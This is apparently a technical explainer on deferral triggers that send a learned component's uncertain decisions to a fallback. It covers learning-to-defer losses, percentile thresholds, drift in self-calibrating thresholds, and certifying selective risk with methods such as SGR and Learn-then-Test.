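The condition can fail when the fallback is a specialist. Jitkrittum and colleagues paired a small image classifier trained on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a larger network trained on every dog picture but few others. A confidence threshold sends the larger network any photograph the small classifier is unsure about, including many of things the larger network has hardly learned to recognise.

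Noisy labels cause a different problem. In another experiment, the training images for 10 or 25 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes had random labels. Both networks learned from these labels, so neither could reliably classify images from those classes. The smaller network had low confidence on these images, so the threshold used up calls to the larger network on inputs where it was no better.

They also studied distribution shift by training both networks on many examples of some classes and few of the rest, then testing them on all classes equally. The larger network did better on the rare classes. The best deferral rule therefore has to account for which inputs the larger network handles better, and the smaller network's confidence does not show this.

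### Predicting the fallback's advantage

The best rule requires an estimate of η₂(x) − η₁(x), but running the fallback to get one would defeat the purpose of the trigger. Jitkrittum and colleagues instead trained a small network to predict the difference from the learned component's output. For each held-out example, the target was +1 if only the fallback was right, −1 if only the learned component was right, and 0 if both were right or both were wrong. With a squared-error loss, the ideal prediction is η₂(x) − η₁(x).

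This "difference rule" takes as input the entropy, the ten highest probabilities and the predicted class. Because it uses the predicted class, it can learn to defer probable dogs and keep probable cars, even when their entropies are equal. In all three problem settings, rules of this type did better than a confidence threshold over a range of deferral rates.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) repeated the dog experiment. The table gives the whole system's accuracy when each rule deferred 25% of the images. The learned component alone was 67.57% accurate.

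| Share of non-dog images in the fallback's training | Fallback alone | Random deferral | Confidence threshold | Difference rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70.79% | 68.38% | 70.01% | 70.17% |
| 4% | 43.07% | 61.45% | 63.69% | 66.12% |
| 2% | 34.10% | 59.20% | 62.94% | 65.42% |

Knowing the fallback's performance added only 0.16 percentage points when the fallback was general-purpose. With either specialist, it added about 2.4 points at this deferral rate and more than 4 points when the system deferred half of the images.

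With the specialists, though, all the rules did worse than the learned component alone. Only 119 of the 1,000 classes are dogs, so a system that must defer a quarter of the images has to send the specialist many that don't show dogs. It would do better to defer fewer. A fixed deferral rate can therefore reduce accuracy even when the system chooses well which images to defer.

The difference rule has weaknesses too. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that it could overfit its training data, even though its network had only two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units. If the learned component's output contains no information about where the fallback fails, the best available prediction of the fallback's accuracy is a constant, and the rule reduces to a confidence threshold.

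### Training the classifier and the deferral rule together

The difference rule leaves the learned component unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag's form of learning to defer can train the component and the deferral rule together, so that the component specialises in cases the expert handles badly.

A published example illustrates the benefit with two groups of data and a classifier that can draw only a straight boundary. An expert classifies the larger group perfectly. A classifier trained alone tries to fit both groups and may fail to separate the classes in either. If it can leave the larger group to the expert, the same classifier can fit the smaller one.

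Their method adds an extra output, "defer", to a classifier with K classes. A softmax function turns the K + 1 scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Call these q₁, …, q_K for the classes and q_d for deferral. For an example with correct class y, the loss is

−ln q_y − 1{expert is right} · ln q_d.

Training raises the output for the correct class, and also raises the output for deferral when the expert is right. When the expert is wrong, only the ordinary classification loss remains.

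Let p_y be the true probability of class y given the input, and let a be the probability that the expert is right. On average, the loss gives weight p_y to each class and weight a to deferral, and these weights add up to 1 + a. The loss is lowest when the outputs are proportional to the weights:

q_y = p_y / (1 + a) and q_d = a / (1 + a).

The deferral output is then the largest exactly when a exceeds every p_y, so the system defers when the expert is more likely to be right than the best possible classifier. If the most likely class has probability 0.7 and the expert is right with probability 0.9, the output for that class is 0.37 and the deferral output is 0.47, so the system defers. This is the best rule above with a calling cost of zero.

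Rearranging the second formula gives an estimate of the expert's accuracy, a = q_d / (1 − q_d). In theory q_d never exceeds one half, but trained networks are often overconfident, and an output of 0.6 would imply that the expert is right 150% of the time. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) credits Verma and Nalisnick with identifying this problem and with an earlier fix, which replaces the softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no estimates, each of which must lie between 0 and 1.

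Cao and colleagues showed that the problem comes from treating deferral as one more class, as the original loss does, and not from the softmax itself. The expert's accuracy isn't part of the class probabilities and need not add up to 1 with them. They proved that any loss that treats deferral and the classes symmetrically leads to unbounded estimates of the expert's accuracy. Capping these estimates at 1 removes the impossible values but leaves the estimates overconfident. Their own loss keeps a softmax for the K classes and separately estimates the probability, between 0 and 1, that the expert is right.

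In one test on CIFAR-100, a simulated expert was right 75% of the time on 60 of the classes and guessed on the others. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the expert's estimated and actual accuracy.

| Training loss | Total error | Coverage | Calibration error | Total error with deferral capped at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original softmax | 24.05% | 60.25% | 18.70% | 42.30% |
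| Separate yes-or-no estimates | 22.81% | 79.76% | 6.10% | 27.19% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 22.48% | 92.63% | 5.58% | 22.48% |

The original method deferred about 40% of the images and still made slightly more errors than the asymmetric version, which deferred about 7%. The last column shows a risk of joint training. A classifier that learns to leave cases to the expert may handle them badly if it later has to decide them. Under the cap, the original method's error rose to 42.30%, while the asymmetric version already deferred less than the cap allowed.

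With a simulated expert that was right 94% of the time on the same 60 classes, the original method made slightly fewer errors than the asymmetric version (18.69% against 19.30%). But it called the expert four times as often, deferring 60% of the images instead of 15%.

### The density-ratio method

Soen and colleagues return to the case where both procedures are already fixed, such as an existing controller and an exact solver. They train a scorer to distinguish two versions of the same data, one reweighted towards examples where the learned component does well and the other towards examples where the fallback does well.

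Each example enters the training data twice. One copy has the label "learned component" and the weight exp(−ℓ₁/γ), where ℓ₁ is that component's loss on the example. The other has the label "fallback" and the weight exp(−ℓ₂/γ), where ℓ₂ is the fallback's loss. The constant γ controls how strongly the weights favour low losses. With γ = 0.5, a loss of 0 gives a weight of 1 and a loss of 1 gives a weight of 0.14. If only the fallback is right on a certain type of input, the copies labelled "fallback" carry more weight, and the scorer learns to defer on that type. The method is named after the ratio of the two reweighted densities, which the scorer estimates.

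In the dog experiment with 25% deferral, the main version of this method reached 66.46% accuracy with the 4% specialist and 65.93% with the 2% specialist. This was 2.8 and 3.0 percentage points better than the confidence threshold, but only 0.3 and 0.5 points better than the difference rule. Those smaller gaps are roughly the size of the variation between training runs.

The methods differed more clearly on images of colon tissue. The learned component was right on about 85.0% of the images and the specialist fallback on about 83.2%. When a quarter of the images went to the fallback, the difference rule left accuracy at 84.94%, while the better of two density-ratio versions raised it to 87.05%. Deferring by density ratio therefore made the pair more accurate than either alone, even though the fallback was the weaker of the two. But a simpler rule, which predicted the fallback's confidence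 and compared it with the learned component's, did just as well, at 87.09%. The density-ratio method was not always best, but the case for it is that it failed less often across the datasets.

The guarantee is also narrower than the method's use in the experiments. Soen and colleagues proved that, with errors counted as 0 or 1, minimizing the training loss yields the best rule for one chosen calling cost. In the experiments, they obtained every deferral rate by moving the threshold of a single trained scorer. The versions closest to the theory reached between 64.67% and 65.75% with the 4% specialist, below the main version.

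### Records of both procedures

An entropy threshold can operate without any data on the fallback, but the trained rules need examples with the input, the correct answer, and the decisions of both the learned component and the fallback. An ordinary operating log is not enough, because it records the fallback's decisions only on inputs that the trigger deferred. To find out whether the fallback would also have helped on the other inputs, the operator has to run it on a sample of them.

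The time needed to collect these records depends on the fallback. Jitkrittum and colleagues used 5,000 held-out images for the CIFAR-100 rules. At 100 ms per decision, the scheduler's solver would process that many jobs in just over eight minutes. A human reviewer who spent two minutes on each case would need about 167 hours. The records also become outdated when either procedure changes or the inputs shift. Soen and colleagues trained the deferral rule on data from the same distribution as the test data, and they warn that a mismatch could reduce performance considerably.

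A simple entropy threshold is a reasonable choice when the fallback is nearly always right, as an exact solver with accurate data should be, or when its advantage over the learned component grows steadily with that component's uncertainty. It may also be the only practical choice when records of the fallback are scarce. The operator can test whether the advantage grows with uncertainty by dividing inputs into entropy bands and running both procedures on a modest sample from each. If the advantage doesn't increase from band to band, entropy is a poor guide to deferral. The operator should test each known type of job separately, because a band's average can hide a type on which the fallback does worse.

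## Choosing the threshold from held-out percentiles

An operator who decides to use an entropy threshold still has to choose its value. A common method needs neither labels nor any runs of the fallback:

1. Run the learned component on n inputs held out from training and record the entropy of each output.
2. Sort the n entropies from smallest to largest.
3. Set τ to the k-th smallest.

A larger k means fewer deferrals.

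Training inputs can't replace held-out inputs for choosing the threshold. For Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 network, a threshold set to defer 5% of the training images deferred 17.7% of the test images.

### Why the rank fixes the deferral rate

Suppose that the n held-out inputs and the new input are exchangeable and that no two of them have the same entropy. Exchangeability makes every ordering of the n + 1 entropies equally likely, so the new entropy has the same chance of taking each rank from 1 to n + 1. It exceeds the k-th smallest held-out entropy exactly when its own rank is k + 1 or higher. There are n + 1 − k such ranks, so

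P(defer) = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) = 1 − k/(n + 1).

With n = 999 and k = 950, the system defers on 50 of the 1,000 possible ranks, or 5% of the time. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) uses the same symmetry to prove that conformal prediction sets contain the right answer as often as promised.

The 5% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new inputs. An operator has only one calibration set, and if it happens to contain many hard inputs, τ will be too high and the system will defer too rarely. If inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, we can calculate exactly how the deferral rate varies between calibration sets. Replacing each entropy by its percentile in the full distribution turns the n calibration scores into uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. Since τ is the k-th smallest score, its percentile follows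 a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, and the share of later inputs above τ follows Beta(n + 1 − k, k).

In the example this is Beta(50, 950). Its variance is 0.05 × 0.95 / 1,001, so its standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points. The table shows how the spread shrinks with more data when the target is 5%.

| Held-out inputs (n) | Rank used (k) | Standard deviation | Deferral rate for the middle 95% of calibration sets |
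|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 4.8 points | 0.1% to 17.6% |
| 99 | 95 | 2.2 points | 1.7% to 10.0% |
| 999 | 950 | 0.7 points | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 9,999 | 9,500 | 0.2 points | 4.6% to 5.4% |

For the scheduler with a 1 ms component and a 100 ms fallback, the third row gives an average decision time between 4.7 and 7.4 ms. The Beta distribution gives a much narrower range than the general-purpose bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv use, which would allow an error of 4.3 percentage points either way with 999 inputs. But the Beta distribution requires independent inputs, and Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that exchangeability alone is not enough.

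An operator who needs a ceiling on the deferral rate, rather than a target for its average, can raise k. With k = 959, the average rate falls to 4.1%, and about 92% of calibration sets give a rate of 5% or less. The rate observed over a limited period varies more, because chance also affects which inputs arrive. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the observed rate follows a Beta-binomial distribution. Over the next 1,000 decisions in the example, the observed rate has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point.

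### Ties and small calibration sets

If several inputs can have the same entropy, the formula gives only an upper limit on the deferral rate, and the actual rate can be far lower. Suppose the scheduler's component gives equal probabilities to all machines for any unfamiliar job, and such jobs make up 8% of traffic. They all have the maximum entropy, ln K. A target of 5% then sets τ to ln K, which no entropy can exceed, so the system never defers. Adding a tiny random number to every score, both in calibration and in use, breaks the ties and restores the 5% rate, but the system then defers only about five in eight of the unfamiliar jobs, chosen at random. If all of them need the fallback, the operator has to lower τ and accept a rate of 8%.

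A small calibration set also limits which rates are available. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that, for prediction sets, the attainable levels are multiples of 1/(n + 1). With 49 calibration inputs, the levels rise in steps of 2%, and a target of 1% needs at least 99 inputs. With fewer, even the largest observed entropy is too low a threshold to guarantee the target. Conformal prediction then usually sets the threshold to infinity, which satisfies a limit on deferrals only because the fallback never runs.

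### A fixed deferral rate says nothing about errors

The proof uses only the order of the entropies, not the correct answers, so it holds however accurate the component is.

Suppose component A makes the right decision on 99.9% of inputs. Component B is a copy of A that swaps the probabilities of the two most likely actions on a randomly chosen fifth of inputs. Swapping probabilities doesn't change their entropy, so A and B have the same entropy on every input. The percentile method therefore gives them the same τ, and both defer the same 5% of inputs. If the errors are spread evenly over the inputs, A is wrong on 0.1% of the decisions it keeps and B on about 20%.

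Thresholds at fixed percentiles can make a component appear cautious. The basic controller in *Agentic Control in Variational Language Models* (2026) sets its thresholds at the 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of an uncertainty score. It answers directly when the score is below the lowest threshold and abstains or escalates when the score is above the highest. It will therefore abstain or escalate on about a tenth of prompts similar to those used to set the thresholds, whether the model gets nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong.

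### A percentile of known failures

If the operator computes the percentile over known failures instead of all inputs, it determines what share of those failures triggers the fallback. Zhang did this for the power-grid controller.

The controller's policy outputs one definite action, not a set of probabilities, so it has no useful policy entropy. Zhang instead trained several critics, which are networks that predict the distribution of future rewards after an action, with penalties for breaking the network's limits. Each critic makes several predictions with different parts of it randomly switched off. If these B predicted distributions are P₁, …, P_B, the uncertainty score is

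(1/B) Σ D(P_b, P*),

where P* is the distribution obtained by averaging their quantiles, and D is the average squared difference between the quantiles of two distributions. The score is high when the critics disagree, which makes it a relative of the value-disagreement trigger in the video-streaming experiment.

Zhang then set the threshold in three steps:

1. For each held-out state, compare the learned policy's long-run reward and constraint violations with those of a reference policy.
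2. Mark the state as critical if the learned policy does worse on either measure by more than a set amount.
3. Set τ at a low quantile, ε, of the scores of the critical states.

With ε = 0.10 and 200 critical states, τ would be the 20th lowest score. The system defers at or above τ, so it would miss 19 of those 200 states. If a new critical state is exchangeable with the 200 and there are no ties, the rank argument gives a probability of 20/201, or just under 10%, that its score is below τ.

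This limits the share of critical states that the trigger misses, which is different from the share of kept decisions that are bad. Missing a tenth of critical states affects 0.1% of decisions if 1% of states are critical, and 3% if 30% are. The method sets no limit on how often the system defers.

The fallback solves an optimisation problem for the current time step, using a simplified model of power flow to find the cheapest settings that respect the limits on voltages, lines and equipment. In simulations of a low-voltage network with 907 connection points, Zhang measured how much of the learned policy's shortfall in critical states this fallback removed. The system had to use the fallback often to miss few failures. With ε = 0.10, the fallback ran in 75.8% of held-out episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess constraint cost and 90.7% of the lost reward. With ε = 0.20, it ran in 61.5% of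 episodes and removed 88.0% of the excess constraint cost.

Conventional novelty detectors recognised unfamiliar conditions nearly as well as the critics did, but they were much worse at ranking how badly the policy would do in them. The rank correlation between score and lost reward was 0.61 for critic disagreement and between −0.22 and −0.16 for the four novelty detectors. A detector that ranks lost reward this poorly would need a very low threshold to catch 90% of the critical states.

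Zhang's rule requires a reference policy, a way to estimate long-run results from each state, and enough examples of failure. The examples came from artificial scenarios such as demand surges, losses of solar power and price spikes. In the tests, Zhang counted a state as critical only if its shortfall was three times the acceptable tolerance, so the 10% limit does not cover milder failures. The limit also stops holding if real failures differ from the artificial ones. Retraining the model requires repeating the calibration, because independently trained sets of critics produce scores on different scales.

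Deferring to the fallback in a critical state also may not help. The label shows only that the learned policy did worse than the reference, and the fallback may not do any better. Because the fallback plans only one step, it might, for example, empty a battery that the network will need in the evening.

### Budgets, rewards and costs

If 200 jobs arrive each second and the solver can handle 10 of them, the operator can defer 5% on average. The ordinary percentile method is exactly suited to this kind of budget of calls. *LEASH* (2026), which concerns computer-use agents that escalate to stronger oversight, describes a budget with two checks. The target was to escalate half the time, so a check on the query would escalate 25% and a check on the agent's actions would escalate a third of the remainder (0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5). The thresholds came from ten rounds of held-out scoring that kept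 all steps of a task together, because steps of one task resemble each other and splitting them would let a scoring model train on near-copies of its test data. The final scoring models were trained on the whole reference set, so their scores may not have quite the same distribution as the held-out scores, and the rank proof applies only approximately.

The operator can also choose τ by running the whole hybrid with several values and keeping the one that earns the most reward in validation. *YRC-Bench* (2025) did this, using every tenth percentile of the scores from trial runs as candidates. This method helps when the trigger depends on more than one score, because a percentile of single scores then doesn't give the deferral rate. Rotman and colleagues, for instance, switched to the fallback only after several uncertain steps in a row. If 5% of scores exceed τ independently, three in a row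 do so once in 8,000 times, but in practice successive scores are related, so the rate can't be calculated from the percentile alone.

The reward has to include a penalty for using the fallback. *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control* (2018) describes the effect of omitting it in a system where a neural network imitates a slower expert controller. The expert generally gets a higher reward than the network, so a search for the highest reward sets the threshold τ to 0 and calls the expert every time. The chosen τ also tends to perform better on the validation tasks than on later ones, because the search favours values that did well on those tasks by chance. Testing it on fresh tasks gives a fairer estimate of its performance.

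If the operator counts each fallback call as equivalent to c errors, they can use labelled examples of both procedures to choose the τ that minimizes the number of errors plus c times the number of calls. The choice depends on how many errors the fallback avoids on inputs with entropy close to τ, not on the average over all deferred inputs. Suppose c is 0.02 and the fallback would avoid 5 errors in every 100 inputs just below τ. Deferring 100 of those inputs adds the equivalent of 2 errors and removes 5, so the operator should lower τ. At the best threshold, the fallback normally avoids c errors per input near τ.

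A fixed deferral budget therefore implicitly sets how many fallback calls the operator will accept to avoid one more error. At a 5% deferral rate, if the fallback avoids one error per 500 additional calls, that number is 500.

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) extends the condition to chains of language models with a threshold at each step. At the best settings, each extra unit of cost buys the same gain in accuracy at every threshold. Otherwise, moving some calls from one threshold to another would improve accuracy for the same money. In tests with eight models and five benchmarks, chains of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing longer chains added at most 0.43 points, so one well-chosen threshold gave most of the benefit.

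### When the inputs drift

A threshold chosen last year may no longer give a 5% deferral rate. If jobs become harder and entropies rise, a fixed τ sends more jobs to the fallback. This adds load, but operators can also treat the higher deferral rate as a warning that the jobs have changed, and they don't need labels to measure it.

Many systems re-estimate τ from recent scores. *EcoDefender* (2025), a design for detecting anomalies in networks of connected devices, adjusts its threshold during operation, using quantiles from a sliding window and a fixed alert budget. Using this method for deferral would keep the fallback's workload steady, but could hide the problem that was increasing it.

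Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a simple version of such a threshold. Let d_t be 1 if the system raises an alarm, or here defers, at step t, and 0 otherwise. With a target rate α and a step size η, the rule is

τ_{t+1} = τ_t + η(d_t − α).

Each deferral raises the threshold a little, and each kept decision lowers it slightly. Adding up the changes over T steps gives

average deferral rate − α = (final τ − initial τ) / (ηT).

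Entropy lies between 0 and ln K, so τ cannot move far and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows. With four actions, η = 0.05 and 10,000 decisions, the average deferral rate must be within about 0.3 percentage points of its target, even if the component has stopped working altogether.

Atarmla simulated a target alarm rate of 10% with scores that varied by one standard deviation around a mean that drifted upwards. When the mean rose by 0.001 standard deviations per step, the alarm rate increased only to 12%, however far the scores had already risen. In another run, the scores rose by eight standard deviations, enough for the original threshold to flag practically every input, but the alarm rate over recent steps never exceeded 14%. A sudden jump of four standard deviations was easier to see because the rate peaked at 26%, but it returned to normal soon afterwards as the threshold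 adjusted. The equations are exact for this update rule and approximate for sliding percentiles.

No detector that uses only the scores can fully solve the problem. Suppose the operator wants to ignore harmless drift of up to v per step in either direction. If a fault raises scores by 2v per step while harmless drift lowers them by v, the scores rise by v per step, exactly as they could from harmless drift alone. Atarmla proved that any detector that tolerates such drift flags this fault no more often than its permitted false-alarm rate.

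An operator can still let τ move to protect the fallback from overload, as long as they also keep the original τ for comparison. If 5% of entropies exceeded the original τ at installation and 30% do now, the entropy distribution has changed, even if the moving threshold still defers 5% of inputs. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026), on monitoring whether a decision rule still suits current data, holds its reference estimate fixed for a similar reason, since re-estimating it would put statistics from different times on different scales.

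The operator cannot tell from the frozen threshold whether the kept decisions have become worse, but can check by running the fallback on a random sample of them and investigating the disagreements. Sampling 1% of the scheduler's kept decisions would mean checking 9,500 for every million decisions it makes. That sample would include about 28 errors at the original error rate of 0.3%, and about 285 if the rate had risen to 3%.

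## Certifying the error rate of the decisions that are kept

A percentile threshold fixes how often the system defers, but labelled data are needed to measure the learned component's error rate on the decisions it keeps (the selective risk). The methods below use such data to compute an upper limit on this risk, with a stated probability that the limit is wrong.

### One threshold, fixed in advance

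Suppose the operator sets τ before looking at any labels, then runs the scheduler's learned component on 1,000 labelled jobs drawn independently from the distribution of jobs it will handle in use. It keeps 950 decisions, of which 3 are wrong, so the observed error rate is 0.32%. But a component with a true error rate of 0.6% on kept decisions would make 3 or fewer errors in 950 about 18% of the time.

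If the true error rate is b, the number of errors among n kept decisions follows a binomial distribution. The chance of seeing k errors or fewer is

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, …, k.

This chance shrinks as b grows. The upper bound, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the value of b at which this chance equals δ, the accepted probability of being wrong. It uses the exact distribution instead of an approximation. With n = 950, k = 3 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.81%.

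| Kept decisions | Errors | Observed rate | Upper bound with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 0 | 0% | 0.31% |
| 950 | 3 | 0.32% | 0.81% |
| 9,500 | 30 | 0.32% | 0.43% |
| 95,000 | 300 | 0.32% | 0.35% |

With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, so b is approximately ln(1/δ)/n, or 3/n for 95% confidence. Certifying an error rate of 1% therefore takes 299 kept decisions without a mistake, and certifying one in a million takes about three million. If one of the kept decisions is wrong, certifying one in a million takes about 4.7 million.

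At two minutes per label, a human reviewer would need 100,000 hours to produce three million labels. The scheduler's solver could produce them in three and a half days, but the count would then measure disagreement with the solver. If the solver is wrong once in 10,000 jobs, its labels can't support a claim that the error rate is one in a million.

The same bound applies to the whole hybrid. If the operator runs all 1,000 jobs through the system, including the fallback, and finds 3 errors, the system's error rate is at most 0.77% with 95% confidence. This number is more useful if nobody needs to know which component made the errors. Both bounds describe an average over jobs from the same distribution as these 1,000, so they don't cover particular groups of jobs or later changes in the distribution.

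### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

Operators usually want to choose τ from the labelled data, so that the component keeps as many decisions as a target error rate allows. The algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv for this purpose, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), uses a binary search:

1. Sort the m labelled examples from least to most confident. With an entropy trigger, this means from highest to lowest entropy.
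2. Take the whole list as the search range.
3. Use the score of the middle example in the range as a trial threshold. The system keeps that example and all the more confident ones.
4. Count the kept decisions and the errors among them, and calculate the binomial bound with δ/⌈log₂ m⌉ in place of δ.
5. If the bound is below the target, continue in the less confident half of the range, which means keeping more decisions. Otherwise, continue in the more confident half.
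6. After ⌈log₂ m⌉ rounds, return the last trial threshold and its bound.

The last trial threshold may be one that missed the target, so an implementation should remember the last one that met it.

Step 4 divides δ among the rounds because each round computes a bound that could fail. With 1,000 examples there are ten rounds. If each bound fails with probability at most 0.005, the probability that any of them fails is at most the sum, 0.05, an argument called a union bound. Dividing δ raises the bound on the error rate for 3 errors in 950 decisions from 0.81% to 1.15%. An operator with a target of 1% could have certified this threshold if it were the only one tested, but SGR has to move to a stricter one.

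In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv reported a guaranteed error rate of at most 1% on CIFAR-10 while keeping 78% of the images. On ImageNet, they reported a guarantee of at most 2% while keeping nearly 60%, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. Both guarantees were meant to hold with 99.9% confidence. The error rates on separate test images were below the targets, at 0.92% and 1.89%.

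The published counts don't support that much confidence, though. At the CIFAR-10 threshold, the classifier kept about 3,900 of 5,000 calibration images and misclassified about 31 of them. If its true error rate were 1%, it would make that few errors about 11% of the time. The bound, calculated as the algorithm specifies, is about 1.5% for CIFAR-10 and 2.3% for ImageNet.

### Thresholds that depend on the labels

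The proof of SGR also has a gap. It applies the binomial bound in each round as if that round's threshold were fixed, but from the second round on, the threshold depends on labels the algorithm has already used. The search has one possible first threshold, two possible second thresholds and four possible third ones. Ten rounds give more than 1,000 possible thresholds, and the labels determine which ten the search visits. Splitting δ over 1,000 thresholds would cover every possibility but would raise the bound in the example to 1.75%.

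The ten-way split is still sufficient if the candidate thresholds are fixed in advance and the true selective risk never falls when the threshold is loosened. If the search used the true risks, it would follow a path of at most ten thresholds that doesn't depend on the labels. A search that wrongly rejects a good threshold moves on to stricter ones, which are also good. It can therefore certify a bad threshold only by passing a bad threshold on that path, and ten bounds cover those cases.

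*Resolution-Aware Experimental Design under Partial Identifiability* (2026) uses a related argument for a search in which a threshold passes only if all stricter thresholds pass. If the true risk is also monotone, only one fixed threshold can cause a false certificate, so δ doesn't need to be split. *HyPAC* (2026), which divides annotation work between language models and people, also relies on a monotone risk to avoid the split.

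SGR doesn't strictly meet either condition, because it takes its candidate thresholds from the calibration scores and selective risk can rise when a threshold is tightened. A safer method is to fix a grid of thresholds before looking at the labels and split δ over the whole grid. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) does this for a system that checks mathematical answers. With ten thresholds, the bound in the scheduler example would again be 1.15%, but it would hold regardless of how the search proceeds or whether the risk is monotone.

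The same paper also describes a version that avoids the split by choosing the threshold on one set of labelled data and certifying it on another, but this leaves less data for certification. If the scheduler's operator used 500 of the 1,000 jobs for each purpose, the certification half would contain about 475 kept decisions. One error among them would give a bound of 1.0%, and two would give 1.3%.

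### Testing in a fixed order

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate threshold, the null hypothesis is that the risk exceeds the target α. The p-value is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of errors if the risk were exactly α. With 3 errors in 950 decisions and a target of 1%, the p-value is 0.015. That is low enough to reject the null hypothesis in a single test at δ = 0.05, but not if δ is split equally across ten tests, at 0.005 each.

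The method can avoid this loss by testing the thresholds in an order fixed in advance, usually from strictest to loosest. Each test uses the full δ, and testing stops at the first failure. The operator then uses the last threshold that passed.

No split is needed because every false certificate requires passing the same threshold. Let τ* be the first candidate in the order whose true risk is above the target. No other candidate with risk above the target can be certified unless τ* passes first. The true risks and the chosen order determine τ*, so it does not depend on the labels, and the chance of wrongly passing it is at most δ.

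This argument doesn't assume that the risk changes steadily with the threshold. But as *CascadeFilter* (2026) points out, if the risk is uneven, an early failure can end the search before it reaches looser thresholds that would have passed. When it is unclear where to start, Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starting points and divide δ among them.

Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, compared these methods on models that choose among options described in text. The models had to identify what a user was asking a voice assistant to do, with five options per request. For each language, Brom treated 2,000 requests as the whole population and drew 10,000 calibration samples of 1,000 requests each from them. Brom could then count how often each method chose a threshold whose true accuracy was below the target. The uncertainty score was the maximum probability, and δ was 5%.

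The "observed rate" method in the table takes the loosest threshold whose observed accuracy meets the target. Each cell gives the share of calibration samples that led to a threshold that failed to deliver the promised accuracy, followed by the average number of decisions kept out of 1,000.

| Model and language | Target accuracy | Observed rate | Learn-then-Test | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 99% | 38.6%; 848 | 1.4%; 338 | 0.2%; 156 |
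| Laya, fine-tuned, Portuguese | 99% | 40.8%; 953 | 1.9%; 851 | 0.2%; 776 |
| Laya English, English | 99% | 53.3%; 503 | 1.1%; 56 | 0.2%; 1 |
| Laya English, English | 95% | 49.7%; 831 | 2.3%; 471 | 0.3%; 694 |

Relying on the observed error rate led to a true error rate above the promised limit about half the time. SGR exceeded the limit far less often than the permitted 5%, so the gap in its proof caused no visible harm here. It usually kept fewer decisions than Learn-then-Test, but in the last row it kept many more, probably because its binary search can skip an early failure that would end a fixed-order scan.

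Two details make the certified methods look slightly better than they are. Samples for which no threshold qualified counted as meeting the guarantee. The candidate thresholds were also the confidences observed in each sample, but Learn-then-Test requires them to be fixed beforehand.

### Errors per input and errors per kept decision

Conformal risk control is a simpler method, and it works well for a slightly different quantity. It chooses the loosest τ for which

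(total loss on the n calibration inputs + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 is the largest possible loss on the next input. If the calibration inputs and the next input are exchangeable, and tightening τ never increases the loss on any input, then the expected loss on the next input is at most α.

For a deferral trigger, the loss is 1 if the component keeps a decision and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. Tightening τ only adds deferrals, so the loss never increases. With 1,000 labelled inputs and a target of 0.5%, the rule selects the loosest threshold that leaves at most four kept errors.

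This limits kept errors per input, which is coverage times selective risk, φ · R. That product is the learned component's share of the total error, so it may be all an operator needs. But limiting the product doesn't limit the selective risk R itself. A component that keeps a tenth of its decisions and is wrong on 5% of those it keeps also makes 0.5 errors per 100 inputs.

Selective risk is harder to control because its denominator, the number of kept decisions, is random and changes with τ. Tightening the threshold can also raise the selective risk. Suppose a component keeps 1,000 decisions and makes 10 errors, a rate of 1%. A stricter threshold removes 500 of the decisions but only 3 of the errors, which leaves 7 errors in 500 decisions, a rate of 1.4%. This happens when many of the errors have high confidence.

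The ratio can be removed by rewriting the condition R ≤ α as

E[g(X) · (ℓ − α)] ≤ 0,

where g(X) is 1 for a kept decision and ℓ is the loss. With α = 1%, each kept error adds 0.99 and each correct kept decision subtracts 0.01. The scheduler's 3 errors and 947 correct decisions give a total of −6.5, so the observed rate meets the target. The total still doesn't move steadily with τ, because tightening the threshold also removes correct decisions that were keeping it low.

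*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) deals with this by limiting how much any one calibration example can affect the result. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) proves a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average and as the calibration set grows very large. For calibration sets of practical size, the paper recommends checking the method on repeated splits of the data.

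### Guarantees on average and with probability 1 − δ

The guarantee of conformal risk control, like the target deferral rate of a percentile threshold, holds only on average over calibration sets. An average risk of 1% could mean a true risk of 0.5% for half of those sets and 1.5% for the other half, and the operator can't tell which half their own set belongs to.

Learn-then-Test guarantees that at most a fraction δ of calibration sets lead to a threshold whose true risk is above the target α. With δ = 0.05, an operator who calibrated 100 separate systems could expect at most about five to miss their targets. The guarantee does not limit how far above α the risk of those systems could be.

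Each kind of guarantee implies a weak version of the other. If the risk is at most 1% for 95% of calibration sets and could be anything for the rest, its average is only certain to be below 6%. Conversely, Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, so an average risk of at most 0.05% ensures that the risk exceeds 1% for no more than 5% of calibration sets. An operator with only a guarantee on the average would therefore need a target twenty times stricter to get 95% confidence.

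The 1 − δ guarantee is more relevant for a component that will run for a long time with one threshold. A guarantee on averages is more suitable if the operator recalibrates often, because good and bad calibration sets then tend to balance out.

### Selective Conformal Risk Control

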